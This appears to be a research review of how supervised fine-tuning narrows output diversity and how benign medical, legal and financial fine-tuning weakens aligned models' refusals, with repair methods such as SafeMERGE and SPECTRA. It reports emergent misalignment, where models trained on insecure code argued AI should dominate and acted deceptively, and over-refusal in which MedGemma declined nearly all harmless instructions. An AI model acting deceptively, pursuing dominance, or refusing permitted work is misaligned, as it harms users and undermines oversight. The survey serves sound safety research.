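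The last term can be negative, for instance when the starting model spreads its probability over many answers that never appear in the target, so the study correctly concludes that SFT isn't inherently biased towards collapse. But the other two terms can never be negative, so they can only push towards fewer answers. When the team trained 10,000 small networks on an artificial language, they were too varied at the smallest training sizes and too uniform at most of the others.

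### Opinion surveys and computer programs

The team then fine-tuned four small models on real people's survey answers, using LoRA and three passes over the data. The answers came from two US surveys, the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES), and from 22 countries in the World Values Survey (WVS). Each prompt contained a description of a person, with characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, followed by a survey question and lettered answer options.

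The human target was the share of pairs of real respondents from the same demographic group who gave the same answer. The team used only combinations of question and group with at least 60 respondents, which left 18,270 for the GSS and about 8,000 for each of the others. Each cell in the table gives the median $R$ before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on all the data.

| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES | Programs |
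|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 / 1.00 | 2.42 / 1.00 | 2.05 / 0.99 | 1.04 / 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 / 1.01 | 2.92 / 1.01 | 2.53 / 1.01 | 1.64 / 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 / 0.99 | 1.04 / 1.02 | 1.10 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 / 1.00 | 2.02 / 1.01 | 1.77 / 1.01 | 0.84 / 1.00 |

These models matched people's diversity mostly without choosing the wrong options. The typical share of probability on those options fell from 32–76% to 6–11%. The target included people whose answers were in the training data, but when the team compared the models with respondents held out from training, the medians were still only 1.01 to 1.05.

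The full GSS training set had 4.7 million examples, but about 3,000 were enough to bring every model within 10% of the target on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could make a model's diversity worse. Qwen3.5 2B started with almost exactly the right diversity on the GSS, but fine-tuning on too little data raised its $R$ to 2.22, which means it lost more than half of its effective choices before more data restored them.

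For the last column, the models wrote 32 Python programs for each of up to 2,647 contest problems from the CodeNet collection. The team compared the programs' structure by counting the edits needed to turn one into another, ignoring comments and variable names. The target was the variety among people's accepted submissions, and both Qwen models started out more varied than that.

This is weaker evidence of real over-diversity than it appears from the table. The human programs all worked, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Failed programs made Olmo 3's base model look more varied in the earlier experiments, and they could be having the same effect here. Only 13.5% of Qwen3.5 4B's outputs were valid Python before fine-tuning, probably because its default settings make it write out its reasoning first. The change for Gemma 2 2B is also small, from about 3% too uniform to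 3% too varied.

All four models had already been instruction-tuned. The surveys therefore show that fine-tuning on human answers can restore variety to a model that had too little, but not how much of a base model's variety survives fine-tuning. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) found a similar recovery in simulated participants in a security experiment. One model produced 19 different combinations of beliefs in 929 simulations before fine-tuning and at least 200 afterwards, compared with 340 among the human participants.

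I expect much less from a typical medical or legal dataset. In the surveys, dozens of people answered effectively the same prompt, so the data contained the diversity the model was supposed to learn. A dataset with one doctor's answer to each question lacks that diversity. Answers written by one or two teacher models, as in the Olmo 3 Think data that Karouzos and colleagues examined, can teach the model at most the teachers' own range.

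Developers can fine-tune on several answers per prompt. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, gave three 7B and 8B models several paraphrases of each correct answer and averaged the loss over them. They wanted a model's sampled answers to differ when it was wrong, because one of the models had given the same false answer ten times in about 12% of its errors on one test. In seven of nine comparisons, disagreement between samples detected errors better after this training than after ordinary SFT. However, paraphrases add no new ideas, so this method would not restore a lost idea such as the pill box.

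### Repeated passes over the same examples

Most developers train on their SFT data more than once. Olmo 3 used two passes, or epochs, and DeepSeek R1 two or three. In the toy example, each pass moved more probability to the phone alarm. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a real model in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. They trained Llama 3 8B Base on 12,000 mathematics problems to give answers without showing any working. Between the first pass and the fourth, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in about 4,000 attempts fell from 82.5% to 63.0%. The model had become very confident in its top answers, most of which were wrong.

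Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, trained Gemma 2 2B for ten passes on worked solutions. The model's final answers, sequences of arithmetic steps and explanations all became less varied, until it mostly repeated one line of reasoning for each problem. Averaging the parameters of an early and a late checkpoint recovered most of the lost ability to solve problems within several attempts, and also improved accuracy on a single attempt.

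*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. They trained the base version of Olmo 3 7B on long reasoning traces, using 51,200 updates in each run. They then tested it on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. After one pass over 51,200 examples, the model's accuracy was 17.7%, and it solved 46.7% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. After sixteen passes over 3,200 examples, its accuracy was 42.3%, and it solved 80.0% of the problems at least once.

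Much of that gain came from learning to finish answers. Across all the tests, models trained for one pass finished only 24% of their answers, while those trained for 32 passes finished about 89%. The entropy of the models' predictions fell with repetition, so their output became less varied token by token. The benefit also had a limit for Qwen3 8B, whose share of problems solved at least once peaked at 70.9% after 16 passes and fell to 61.4% after 128. Repetition seems to help while the model is still learning the format, but sixteen attempts are too few to reveal the kind of loss that appeared over thousands of attempts.

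### Changing the loss

The earlier view, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) set out in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, is that the training loss itself reduces diversity. They point out that cross-entropy never stops taking probability from every alternative to the example's token, however sensible. If four tokens have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% and the example answer contains the third, one update changes their scores in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1.

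Their replacement, GEM, takes more from the model's favourite wrong guesses and less from rare alternatives. Its loss for an example answer $y^\star$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log \pi(y\mid x)]-\log\pi(y^\star\mid x),\qquad q\propto\pi^{1/\tau}$$

where training treats $q$ as fixed during each update. At $\tau=1$ this has the same effect as cross-entropy. At the team's setting of 0.7, the four changes become −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06. The pressure also fades sooner. Once the example answer has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, GEM pushes about seven times less than cross-entropy does.

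The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for three passes over chat answers written by other models. Training with GEM left the model with an entropy of 0.76, compared with 0.42 for cross-entropy. The two versions solved almost the same share of HumanEval's programming exercises in one attempt (32.6% with GEM and 32.7% with cross-entropy), but the GEM version solved 82.5% at least once in 100 attempts, compared with 75.5% for the cross-entropy version. Scores on six general tests fell by an average of 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 points with cross-entropy.

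GEM raises the probability of rare answers whether they are good or bad, which is a drawback in medicine. Its optimum is proportional to $p^\tau$, which is flatter than the data distribution. In the earlier prescribing example, the ideal GEM model would raise the share of leeches from 10% to 15%.

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) introduces TOFU, which combines GEM with a weighting that gives more influence to tokens that the model assigns fairly low probability. The table shows the results for OLMo 2 13B, a true base model, after fine-tuning on general instructions. Lower Self-BLEU means more varied answers, and a judge model scored quality from 0 to 5.

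| Training | Stories, Self-BLEU / quality | Short instructions, Self-BLEU / quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 / 3.7 | 13.9 / 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 24.5 / 4.8 | 45.0 / 4.3 |
| GEM | 13.2 / 4.6 | 27.0 / 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 / 4.6 | 21.3 / 4.1 |

Fine-tuning with cross-entropy made answers more alike in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task. The exception was the story task with Qwen3 8B, which had already been through post-training. TOFU didn't make the two model families with existing safeguards comply with harmful requests more often.

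Klypa and Cherednichenko call the loss of diversity an inherent characteristic of standard SFT. They compared each model with its own starting point, while the survey study compared it with people, so their claim and the seemingly opposite survey result can both be true. A base model can lose variety during fine-tuning and still end up closer to the range of answers in the data. The datasets also differed, since the surveys supplied many human answers to each prompt.

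Flattening the model's probabilities at every token can hurt when most tokens have only one right value. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) therefore encourage variety only where the model's top few tokens leave room for alternatives. After fine-tuning on mathematics and then reinforcement learning, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 37.7% on eight tests with their fine-tuning loss, 35.7% with cross-entropy and 32.7% with GEM. The idea would suit medicine, where a dose may have one right value but a patient may have several suitable treatments, but they tested it only on mathematics.

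### Missing evidence on medical, legal and financial models

No published study appears to measure how many distinct, correct answers a named medical, legal or financial model gives to the same question compared with the model it was fine-tuned from. Studies of these models usually test whether fine-tuning made them more accurate. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025), for instance, evaluates medical fine-tuning by benchmark accuracy and by the fluency, coherence and factual consistency of the answers.

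The closest evidence comes from outside medicine. *Narrowing the Horizon* compared the variety of keywords in models' answers about social problems. ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate, seemed to keep more of this variety than the general post-trained models, but less than the base models. This is only one specialised model, and its training differed from the others' in more than subject matter. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, further training made small models' teaching materials more varied than a prompt asking for variety did, but only 76% of the mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 8B wrote after DPO could be solved. A medical test of diversity would also need to check the quality of the outputs.

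## What domain fine-tuning does to the rate of unacceptable outputs

Domain fine-tuning can make an aligned model's trained refusals less reliable. A base model has had no alignment training, but it may refuse some harmful requests, as Olmo 3's base model did, because its corpus contains refusals. Fine-tuning a base model on case reports or court judgments adds no refusals unless the data includes them. It probably makes abusive text rarer, since case reports contain little of it, but it also gives the model more expert knowledge to use in a harmful answer.

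A medical model that explains how to hide a drug error from a patient may have lost its safeguards in fine-tuning or may never have had any, and only a test of the checkpoint it started from can show which. Nearly all the controlled evidence comes from models that were aligned before fine-tuning. The closest example of a model without safeguards is TinyLlama, a small chat model that Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned on medical, legal and financial data in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*. TinyLlama refused none of 200 harmful requests before this training and at most about 3% of them afterwards. Because its refusal rate started at zero, this test could not show whether fine-tuning did further harm.

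### The first evidence from harmless data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear report that fine-tuning on harmless data can make an aligned model less safe. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests covering uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the percentage that scored 5, the most harmful.

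| Model | Alpaca, before / after | Dolly, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 / 31.8 | 4.5 / 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3 / 16.1 | 0.6 / 12.1 |

The starting rates differ between datasets because each came with its own system prompt, which stayed the same before and after training. Requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected by the loss of safety, perhaps because the original safety data covered them less well. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made this loss worse, but extra passes over the data did not always do so.

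Alpaca and Dolly are general instruction datasets in which an assistant complies with requests on many subjects. They could teach compliance more effectively than a narrow set of radiology reports would, so the result may not apply to domain fine-tuning.

### Medical models and the models they came from

Fine-tuning on medical data can have a similar effect. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune three aligned models on a harmless medical dataset, then asked them 5,000 harmful questions. They repeated the fine-tuning after having an aligned Llama model rewrite the training answers as clearly itemised text with the same meaning. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

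| Model | Before fine-tuning | Original medical answers | Rewritten medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| Mistral | 16.0 | 41.2 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2 | 4.1 | 11.1 | 6.3 |

Rewriting the answers removed nearly all of the increase for Llama 3, about two thirds for Qwen2 and only a seventh for Mistral. The medical content stayed the same, so some of the increase must have come from the form of the answers. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the itemised layout, but an aligned model wrote the new versions and may also have given them an assistant's tone.

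Fine-tuning on other subjects did less damage to some aligned models. After training on Python code, Llama 3 and Qwen2 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers, but Mistral's rate of unsafe answers rose from 16.0% to 29.8%.

Models released for medical use can also be compared with the models they were fine-tuned from. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models in Japanese on 2,345 three-turn conversations in which the requests became gradually more unethical. The cases came from 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association. Two judge models scored every answer from 1 to 10, where higher is safer. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60, and II-Medical-8B, a medical model fine-tuned from it, scored 4.50. For the 32B versions, the score fell from 6.40 to 4.85.

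These are average scores, so they don't show how many more answers became unacceptable. The two medical models also belong to the same family, so the comparison tests roughly one training recipe at two sizes. It does rule out small size as the reason medical models do badly in such tests, because the models in each pair are the same size and the larger medical model's score fell more.

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, covered more recipes. They had 72 models control a simulated robot in a patient's room and gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. Another model judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

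The team could pair fourteen of the medical models with a general counterpart. Seven had a lower violation rate than their counterpart, and on average the medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference well within chance. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe at 4B and safer at 27B. Nakao and Takemoto explain the lack of an overall benefit by noting that developers train medical models to comply with clinical instructions, which may erode refusals. That could explain why some models became less safe, but not why half became safer. Knowing only that a model is medical therefore seems to be of little help in predicting whether it is safer than its counterpart.

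### Law and finance

*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong et al., 2025) extends the question to law and finance. It contains 2,635 harmful requests, each of which violates a professional code for lawyers, doctors or financial analysts, and all three expert reviewers had to agree on each one. A typical request is for the best way to show only the profitable years in a performance report. Of two financial models given this request, FS-LLaMA replied that some advisers highlight strong quarters when pitching to new clients, while FinGPT refused because the report would be misleading.

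Several models specialised for law and finance had the worst scores of the 19 tested. According to Hui and colleagues, the legal models often treated unethical requests as client questions and answered with workarounds or litigation strategies. General safety data would do little to prevent this, since lawyers spend much of their time looking for ways around problems. The medical model Meditron-7B had trouble with subtle cases, such as whether a doctor may withhold a test result. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best overall.

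The groups of models being compared differ in much more than their field. Many of the specialised models have only 7B parameters and come from 2023 or 2024, and the study did not test the checkpoints they started from. The results are therefore weak evidence that specialisation caused the failures, though they are good evidence that someone choosing a specialised model can't assume it will follow the profession's ethics.

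### Small increases, and a collapse that never happened

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Paramkusham's experiment, which is also the most systematic. It tested every combination of three small chat models, three fields, clean and deliberately confusing training data, four training methods and three random seeds, in 216 runs. Unlike TinyLlama, the other two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, have safeguards. The table shows the percentage of 200 harmful requests that these two did not refuse, before and after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on clean data.

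| Model | Before | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 11.2 |

Across both kinds of training data, the rate rose in 11 of 12 cases, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Paramkusham calls this increase modest, and it is much smaller than the one Qi and colleagues found. An increase of this size still matters when the starting rate is low. Together, the two models failed to refuse 5.0% of requests before fine-tuning and 8.3% after, and Gemma's rate after medical training was almost eight times its original rate.

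The experiment also measured truthfulness, using a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA that scores how much probability a model puts on true answers. Gemma fell from 53.1% to 46.2% after medical training and to 47.5% after financial training. Llama improved by about two points after legal and financial training. Gemma therefore became less truthful as well as more compliant with harmful requests, and testing only refusals would not have shown the drop in truthfulness.

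An earlier version of the same paper had reported a much larger change, with Llama 3.2 1B's rate of harmful compliance rising from 13% to 70% after legal fine-tuning. The scoring program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I can't", written with a straight apostrophe. The fine-tuned model often used a curly one, so the program counted those refusals as harmful compliance. Once the program treated both apostrophes alike, the rate after legal training was 10.2%, and the large increase disappeared. The corrected figures still rely on keywords, so they also count irrelevant replies as failures.

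Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence of small effects in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*. They trained five aligned models on five practical tasks, including writing database queries and summarising conversations, and then asked them 700 harmful questions. In the worst of the 25 results, which is the one quoted in the introduction, training Mistral 7B on clean data to write computer commands raised its rate of harmful answers from 11.7% to 21.3%. Mistral's average over the five tasks was 15.2%. None of the other four models' rates changed by more than 2.3 percentage points on any task.

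Studies disagree even about the same model, Llama 2 7B Chat. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, it gave harmful answers to at most 0.9% of the questions after training on clean data. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, fine-tuned it on grade-school mathematics, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 5.0% to 27.8%. Mathematics training also sharply weakened the ordinary model's safety in *Safety Pretraining*, so fine-tuning can increase harmful answers even when the subject doesn't resemble anything dangerous.

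The teams used different harmful questions, judges and training settings. Yang and colleagues trained for one pass at a low learning rate, but this can't fully explain the small increases they found, because Paramkusham also found small increases with three passes and a learning rate ten times as high. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time on a common test. Benign fine-tuning can clearly weaken an aligned model's safety, but no published result can be used to predict how much a particular dataset will weaken a particular model.

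### Why refusals weaken

Qi and colleagues proposed forgetting as one cause. The SFT loss counts only the examples in the new dataset, so if none of them contains a harmful request, the loss does not penalize updates that weaken the model's refusals. They also suggested that usefulness and caution can conflict, so training a model only to give useful answers can make it less cautious.

Measurements inside a model suggest that fine-tuning weakens the refusals without removing them. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 2 7B Chat with a medical version of it. Subtracting the average internal activity on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones gives a direction, a list of numbers that shows how the activity changes when the model is about to refuse. In the medical version, the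 signal along this direction was about a quarter weaker at the layer examined. This was mainly because earlier layers passed on less of the information that a prompt was harmful; almost none of the loss came from the examined layer's own parameters. This detailed comparison covers only one pair of models.

Fine-tuning may also raise the rate of harmful answers by changing how answers begin, since alignment, as noted earlier, often affects mainly the first few tokens. Suppose a model opens its response to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time and a direct answer 1% of the time, and always continues as it began. Medical training examples nearly all begin with a direct answer. If training on them multiplies the odds of a direct opening by 20, the rate of harmful answers rises from 1% to 17%, even if nothing else changes in how the model handles harmful subjects. This could help explain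 why the form of the training answers mattered so much in the experiment with rewritten medical data.

Safety may also not be fully separable from other abilities. Paramkusham cites a finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that the directions in a model's parameters that matter for safety overlap with those that matter for general ability. If so, an update that improves medical reasoning would also disturb refusals. But the overlap can't be complete, because some of the repairs described below restore refusals with hardly any loss of accuracy.

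These mechanisms can operate together, but they require different precautions. Developers can address forgetting by including reminders of safe behavior in the training data, and a weakness in the opening words by including examples that begin the right way. If safety and ability overlap heavily, any repair will reduce ability somewhat, so developers should measure both.

### Wrong answers in the training data

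The training data discussed so far was correct, but real domain data contains outdated doses, misquoted statutes and bad investment advice, and a model fine-tuned on them will learn to repeat them. Narrow bad examples may also make the model misbehave on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Ouyang and colleagues recount in their study of GPT-4o that Betley and colleagues and OpenAI trained versions of GPT-4 to write insecure code without warning the user. On prompts unrelated to code, the models later argued that AI should dominate, gave unsafe advice and behaved deceptively.

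One possible explanation is that a model infers what kind of character is speaking and writes accordingly. Someone who provides insecure code without saying so is more likely than a random programmer to be careless or malicious. Training on many such examples could make the model more likely to write as that kind of character in any context, including conversations about medicine or politics.

To find out how much bad data it takes to raise the rate of unacceptable outputs, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, each from code, finance, health or law. In each set, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the examples were correct. For every field except code, they ran one series with obvious errors and another with subtle ones.

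In finance, health and law, accuracy rose steeply between 10% and 25% correct data and then levelled off. The team puts the threshold for reliable behaviour at 50% correct data. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions became noticeable only when more than 75% of the data was wrong. Subtle errors harmed alignment more than obvious ones in finance and law, but not in health. Wrong code had no visible effect on alignment at any proportion, which seems surprising given the insecure-code result. Perhaps this is because honest programmers often write faulty code, so a concealed security hole is stronger evidence of bad character than a bug is.

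The paper contradicts itself about the effect of 10–25% incorrect data. One passage describes the effect on both accuracy and alignment as insignificant, while another reports a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers. The chart captions support the first passage on alignment.

A larger problem is that the study has no model fine-tuned on fully correct data. The point marked "100% correct" in its charts is GPT-4o before any fine-tuning. When a model trained on 90% correct data does worse than that, the cause could be the incorrect 10% or fine-tuning itself, which the work of Qi and colleagues shows is a realistic possibility. The thresholds are therefore a rough guide at best. They do suggest that broad misalignment takes much more bad data than a careful developer would let through, although a few wrong doses in the data can still do harm if the model repeats them.

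Confusing questions in the training data seem to matter less than wrong answers. In half of Paramkusham's runs, a misleading statement preceded the question in about 60% of the training examples, while most of the answers stayed correct. The models trained on this data were not consistently less truthful or less likely to refuse than those trained on clean data.

### Reminders and refusals

The simplest remedy is a reminder in the prompt. Nakao and Takemoto added an instruction to be responsible and not produce harmful content to the prompts of the 17 least safe models in their test, several of them medical. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%, but MedGemma 4B's refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%, which would make it useless as a health attendant.

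Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data works better, though not everywhere. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to the data, the rate after fine-tuning was 21.8%. It was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, so adding more than 250 made little difference, and the rate stayed at about four times the original. They attribute the remaining gap to the training method, because the original safeguards came from RLHF and the added examples were used only in SFT.

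Djuhera and colleagues got better results with a similar mixture on biomedical data. They fine-tuned four aligned models on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful answers on one test, followed by accuracy on PubMedQA.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | With safety examples | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0 / 55.2 | 12.5 / 72.6 | 12.2 / 71.2 | 8.1 / 72.2 |
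| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 / 74.4 | 23.5 / 78.8 | 11.8 / 78.5 | 9.1 / 79.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2 / 73.6 | 26.0 / 79.6 | 12.5 / 80.0 | 8.5 / 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2 / 73.2 | 20.2 / 78.8 | 13.1 / 79.2 | 11.1 / 79.5 |

Safety examples lowered the rate for three of the models to roughly its original level or below, with almost no loss of accuracy. They barely changed Llama 2's rate on this dataset, although they cut it from 27.8% to 7.5% after mathematics training.

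Whether the method helps can depend on the choice of safety examples. When Paramkusham mixed in preferred answers from a well-known collection of human preference data, the failure-to-refuse rate in the two models with safeguards was on average 9.6 percentage points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. The results also varied widely with the random seed. After three otherwise identical runs on financial data, Gemma 2 2B failed to refuse 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% of the requests.

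The "safety" data itself is a likely cause of the increase, because most of its preferred answers are helpful replies, not refusals. Training Gemma on this data alone, with no financial or medical text, raised its rate of unacceptable outputs from 1.5% to 24.5%. In law and finance, the runs with safety data also used over four times as many domain examples, which may have raised the rate further. DPO on the same collection had no effect. Its loss stayed at 0.69, its value before any learning, so that run doesn't show whether a working DPO stage would help.

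### Merging and repairing layers

SafeMERGE, the last column of the table above, changes the model after fine-tuning. It needs a second adapter, trained on harmful requests paired with safe answers, which a developer can reuse for any field. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and the method determines separately for each layer whether to mix the two adapters.

For each layer, it first subtracts the parameters of the base model from those of the aligned model. The difference, $V$, represents what alignment changed. The method then projects the domain update $\Delta W_f$ onto the directions in $V$ and measures the cosine between the update and its projection:

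$$\rho=\cos\!\left(\Delta W_f,\;C\,\Delta W_f\right),\qquad C=\frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

A low $\rho$ means that fine-tuning pushed the layer in directions that alignment had not used. If $\rho$ falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method replaces the update with a weighted average of the domain update and the safety update $\Delta W_s$:

$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}}=\alpha\,\Delta W_f+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s$$

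The other layers keep their domain training. On PubMedQA, all four models gave fewer harmful answers with this method than with safety examples mixed in, and three gave fewer than their original aligned versions. Paramkusham tried a cruder merge that added half of a safety update to every layer. Failures to refuse rose by a further 1.3 points on average, and Gemma's truthfulness fell by another 3.8 points. The safety update came from the same unsuitable data, so this wasn't a fair test of merging.

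SafeMERGE's low rates of unacceptable outputs may come with more refusals of harmless requests. When Chhabra and colleagues applied it to five medical, legal and financial models and gave them 1,000 harmless instructions, false refusals rose by 11 to 19 percentage points. The accuracy tests in Djuhera and colleagues' main comparison would not detect this increase, because they contain few requests that a cautious model might refuse. However, Chhabra and colleagues are promoting a rival method.

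That method, SPECTRA, appeared in November 2026 and needs no further training. It takes the refusal direction $r$ from the original aligned model and strengthens it in one layer of the fine-tuned model. If $h$ is the layer's output, the new output is

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\,r$$

where $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the output that is most active on harmful prompts. A harmful request should produce a large value of $r^{\top}\Pi h$ and a strong push towards refusal. For a harmless one the value should be close to zero, so the answer hardly changes.

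The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests that five publicly available specialised models complied with before and after the repair. The general test has 100 requests, and the other test contains requests from each model's own field.

| Model | General test, before / after | Own field, before / after | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0 / 0 | 28.8 / 11.6 | +0.2 |
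| Llama 2, law | 0 / 0 | 17.0 / 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 0 / 0 | 8.5 / 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1 / 0 | 20.0 / 5.4 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21 / 0 | 71.8 / 7.0 | +1.3 |

Accuracy in the models' own fields stayed within about three points of its earlier level. The repair hardly helped the financial Llama model, where the change amounts to two answers out of 142. The team tuned the strength of the repair separately for each model, so a developer using untested settings might see smaller gains. The table has no figures for the original aligned models on the field tests, so it doesn't show how many of these failures fine-tuning had caused.

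Yang and colleagues repair a fine-tuned model by copying a small share of its parameters back from the aligned original, then undoing some of the copies if the model gets worse at its task. Across 125 fine-tuned models, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and task performance fell by 2.93%. But 100 of those models appear to have had harmful examples mixed into their training data. The 25 trained on clean data averaged only 4.7% before repair, so the overall reduction mostly reflects the repair of models trained on harmful examples rather than models changed by benign fine-tuning.

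Before any repair, all three Llama models in the SPECTRA experiment scored perfectly on the general safety test but complied with 8% to 29% of the harmful requests from their own fields. A hospital or law firm that ran only the general test would have missed these failures.

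## Methods for keeping diversity while keeping unacceptable outputs rare

If alignment erases an unusual answer from a model, only further training can bring it back. If the model could still produce the answer but almost never does, a different prompt or sampling method may be enough.

### Whether the aligned model still holds the lost answers

Steerability is a model's ability to adopt a stated perspective when told to. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training a model towards one perspective makes it harder to steer to the opposite one. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with one answer for each end of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each end. They used all the questions about work and family only for testing.

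With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every test question when the prompt named no perspective. As training went on, they also stopped following instructions to answer from the other side. Weakening the KL penalty in RLHF and DPO made this worse. The models' ability to identify which of two answers expressed a given view fell at much the same rate as their steerability. Only a small share of the failures were cases where a model recognised the right answer but didn't give it.

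Recognition and steerability also recovered together. The final Llama 3.1 checkpoints scored near zero on both. After a small number of fine-tuning updates on recognition questions alone, they scored above 90% on both with new questions and mostly kept their trained default.

The near-zero scores don't prove that the knowledge was gone. A question counted as recognised only if the model matched both views to the right answers, so a model that always picked the trained side would score zero even if it retained the knowledge. Some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing option could still generate arguments for it, although further training weakened this ability too. The quick recovery also suggests that training blocked access to the other view more than it erased it. However, the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar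 tasks.

Models can also fail to produce a range of answers that they can describe. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A every time in 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1.0. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

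Error here is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the target. Over five tasks, GPT-4o's average error was 0.52 when it gave one answer per call and 0.03 when it described the whole distribution in a single call. The 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, because the prompts stated the target and the model could copy it.

A test on 100 US opinion questions was fairer because the model had to estimate the public's answers itself. GPT-4o's error was 0.46 when it answered as 100 simulated people and 0.22 when it directly estimated the share of the public giving each answer. An error of 0.22 is still large, but the model evidently had more information about the range of opinion than its individual answers reflected.

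Base models sampled from a stated distribution more accurately than their aligned versions, though not reliably. The average error was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 for its aligned version. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 0.20 before alignment and 0.54 after. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was further pretrained on trillions of tokens without instructions, had an error of 0.17. This suggests that domain fine-tuning through continued pretraining can leave a base model's sampling ability intact.

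### Why a higher temperature isn't enough

On some of these tasks, GPT-4o's top two tokens differed by 14 nats, meaning that the natural logarithms of their probabilities differed by 14. Temperature divides that difference by $T$, so the odds of the top token against the second are

$$e^{14}\approx 1{,}200{,}000 \text{ to } 1 \;\text{ at } T=1, \qquad e^{14/2}\approx 1{,}100 \text{ to } 1 \;\text{ at } T=2$$

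OpenAI's interface allows a maximum temperature of 2, but a user would need nearly 17 to bring the odds down to 70 to 30. Even with the smallest gap that Jang and colleagues found, 3.75 nats, the user would need a temperature of 4.4 to reach those odds.

Removing the limit wouldn't help either, since a higher temperature also raises the chance of every other token. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 65,029 tokens, of which two are good answers 14 nats apart and the rest are nonsense, 30 nats below the more likely good answer. At a temperature of 17, only about one draw in 7,700 would be a good answer.

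A more careful approach is to raise the temperature only where a random choice does no harm. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, define the risk of sampling at a given point as

$$\text{risk}(x)=R(x)-\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[R([x,v])\big]$$

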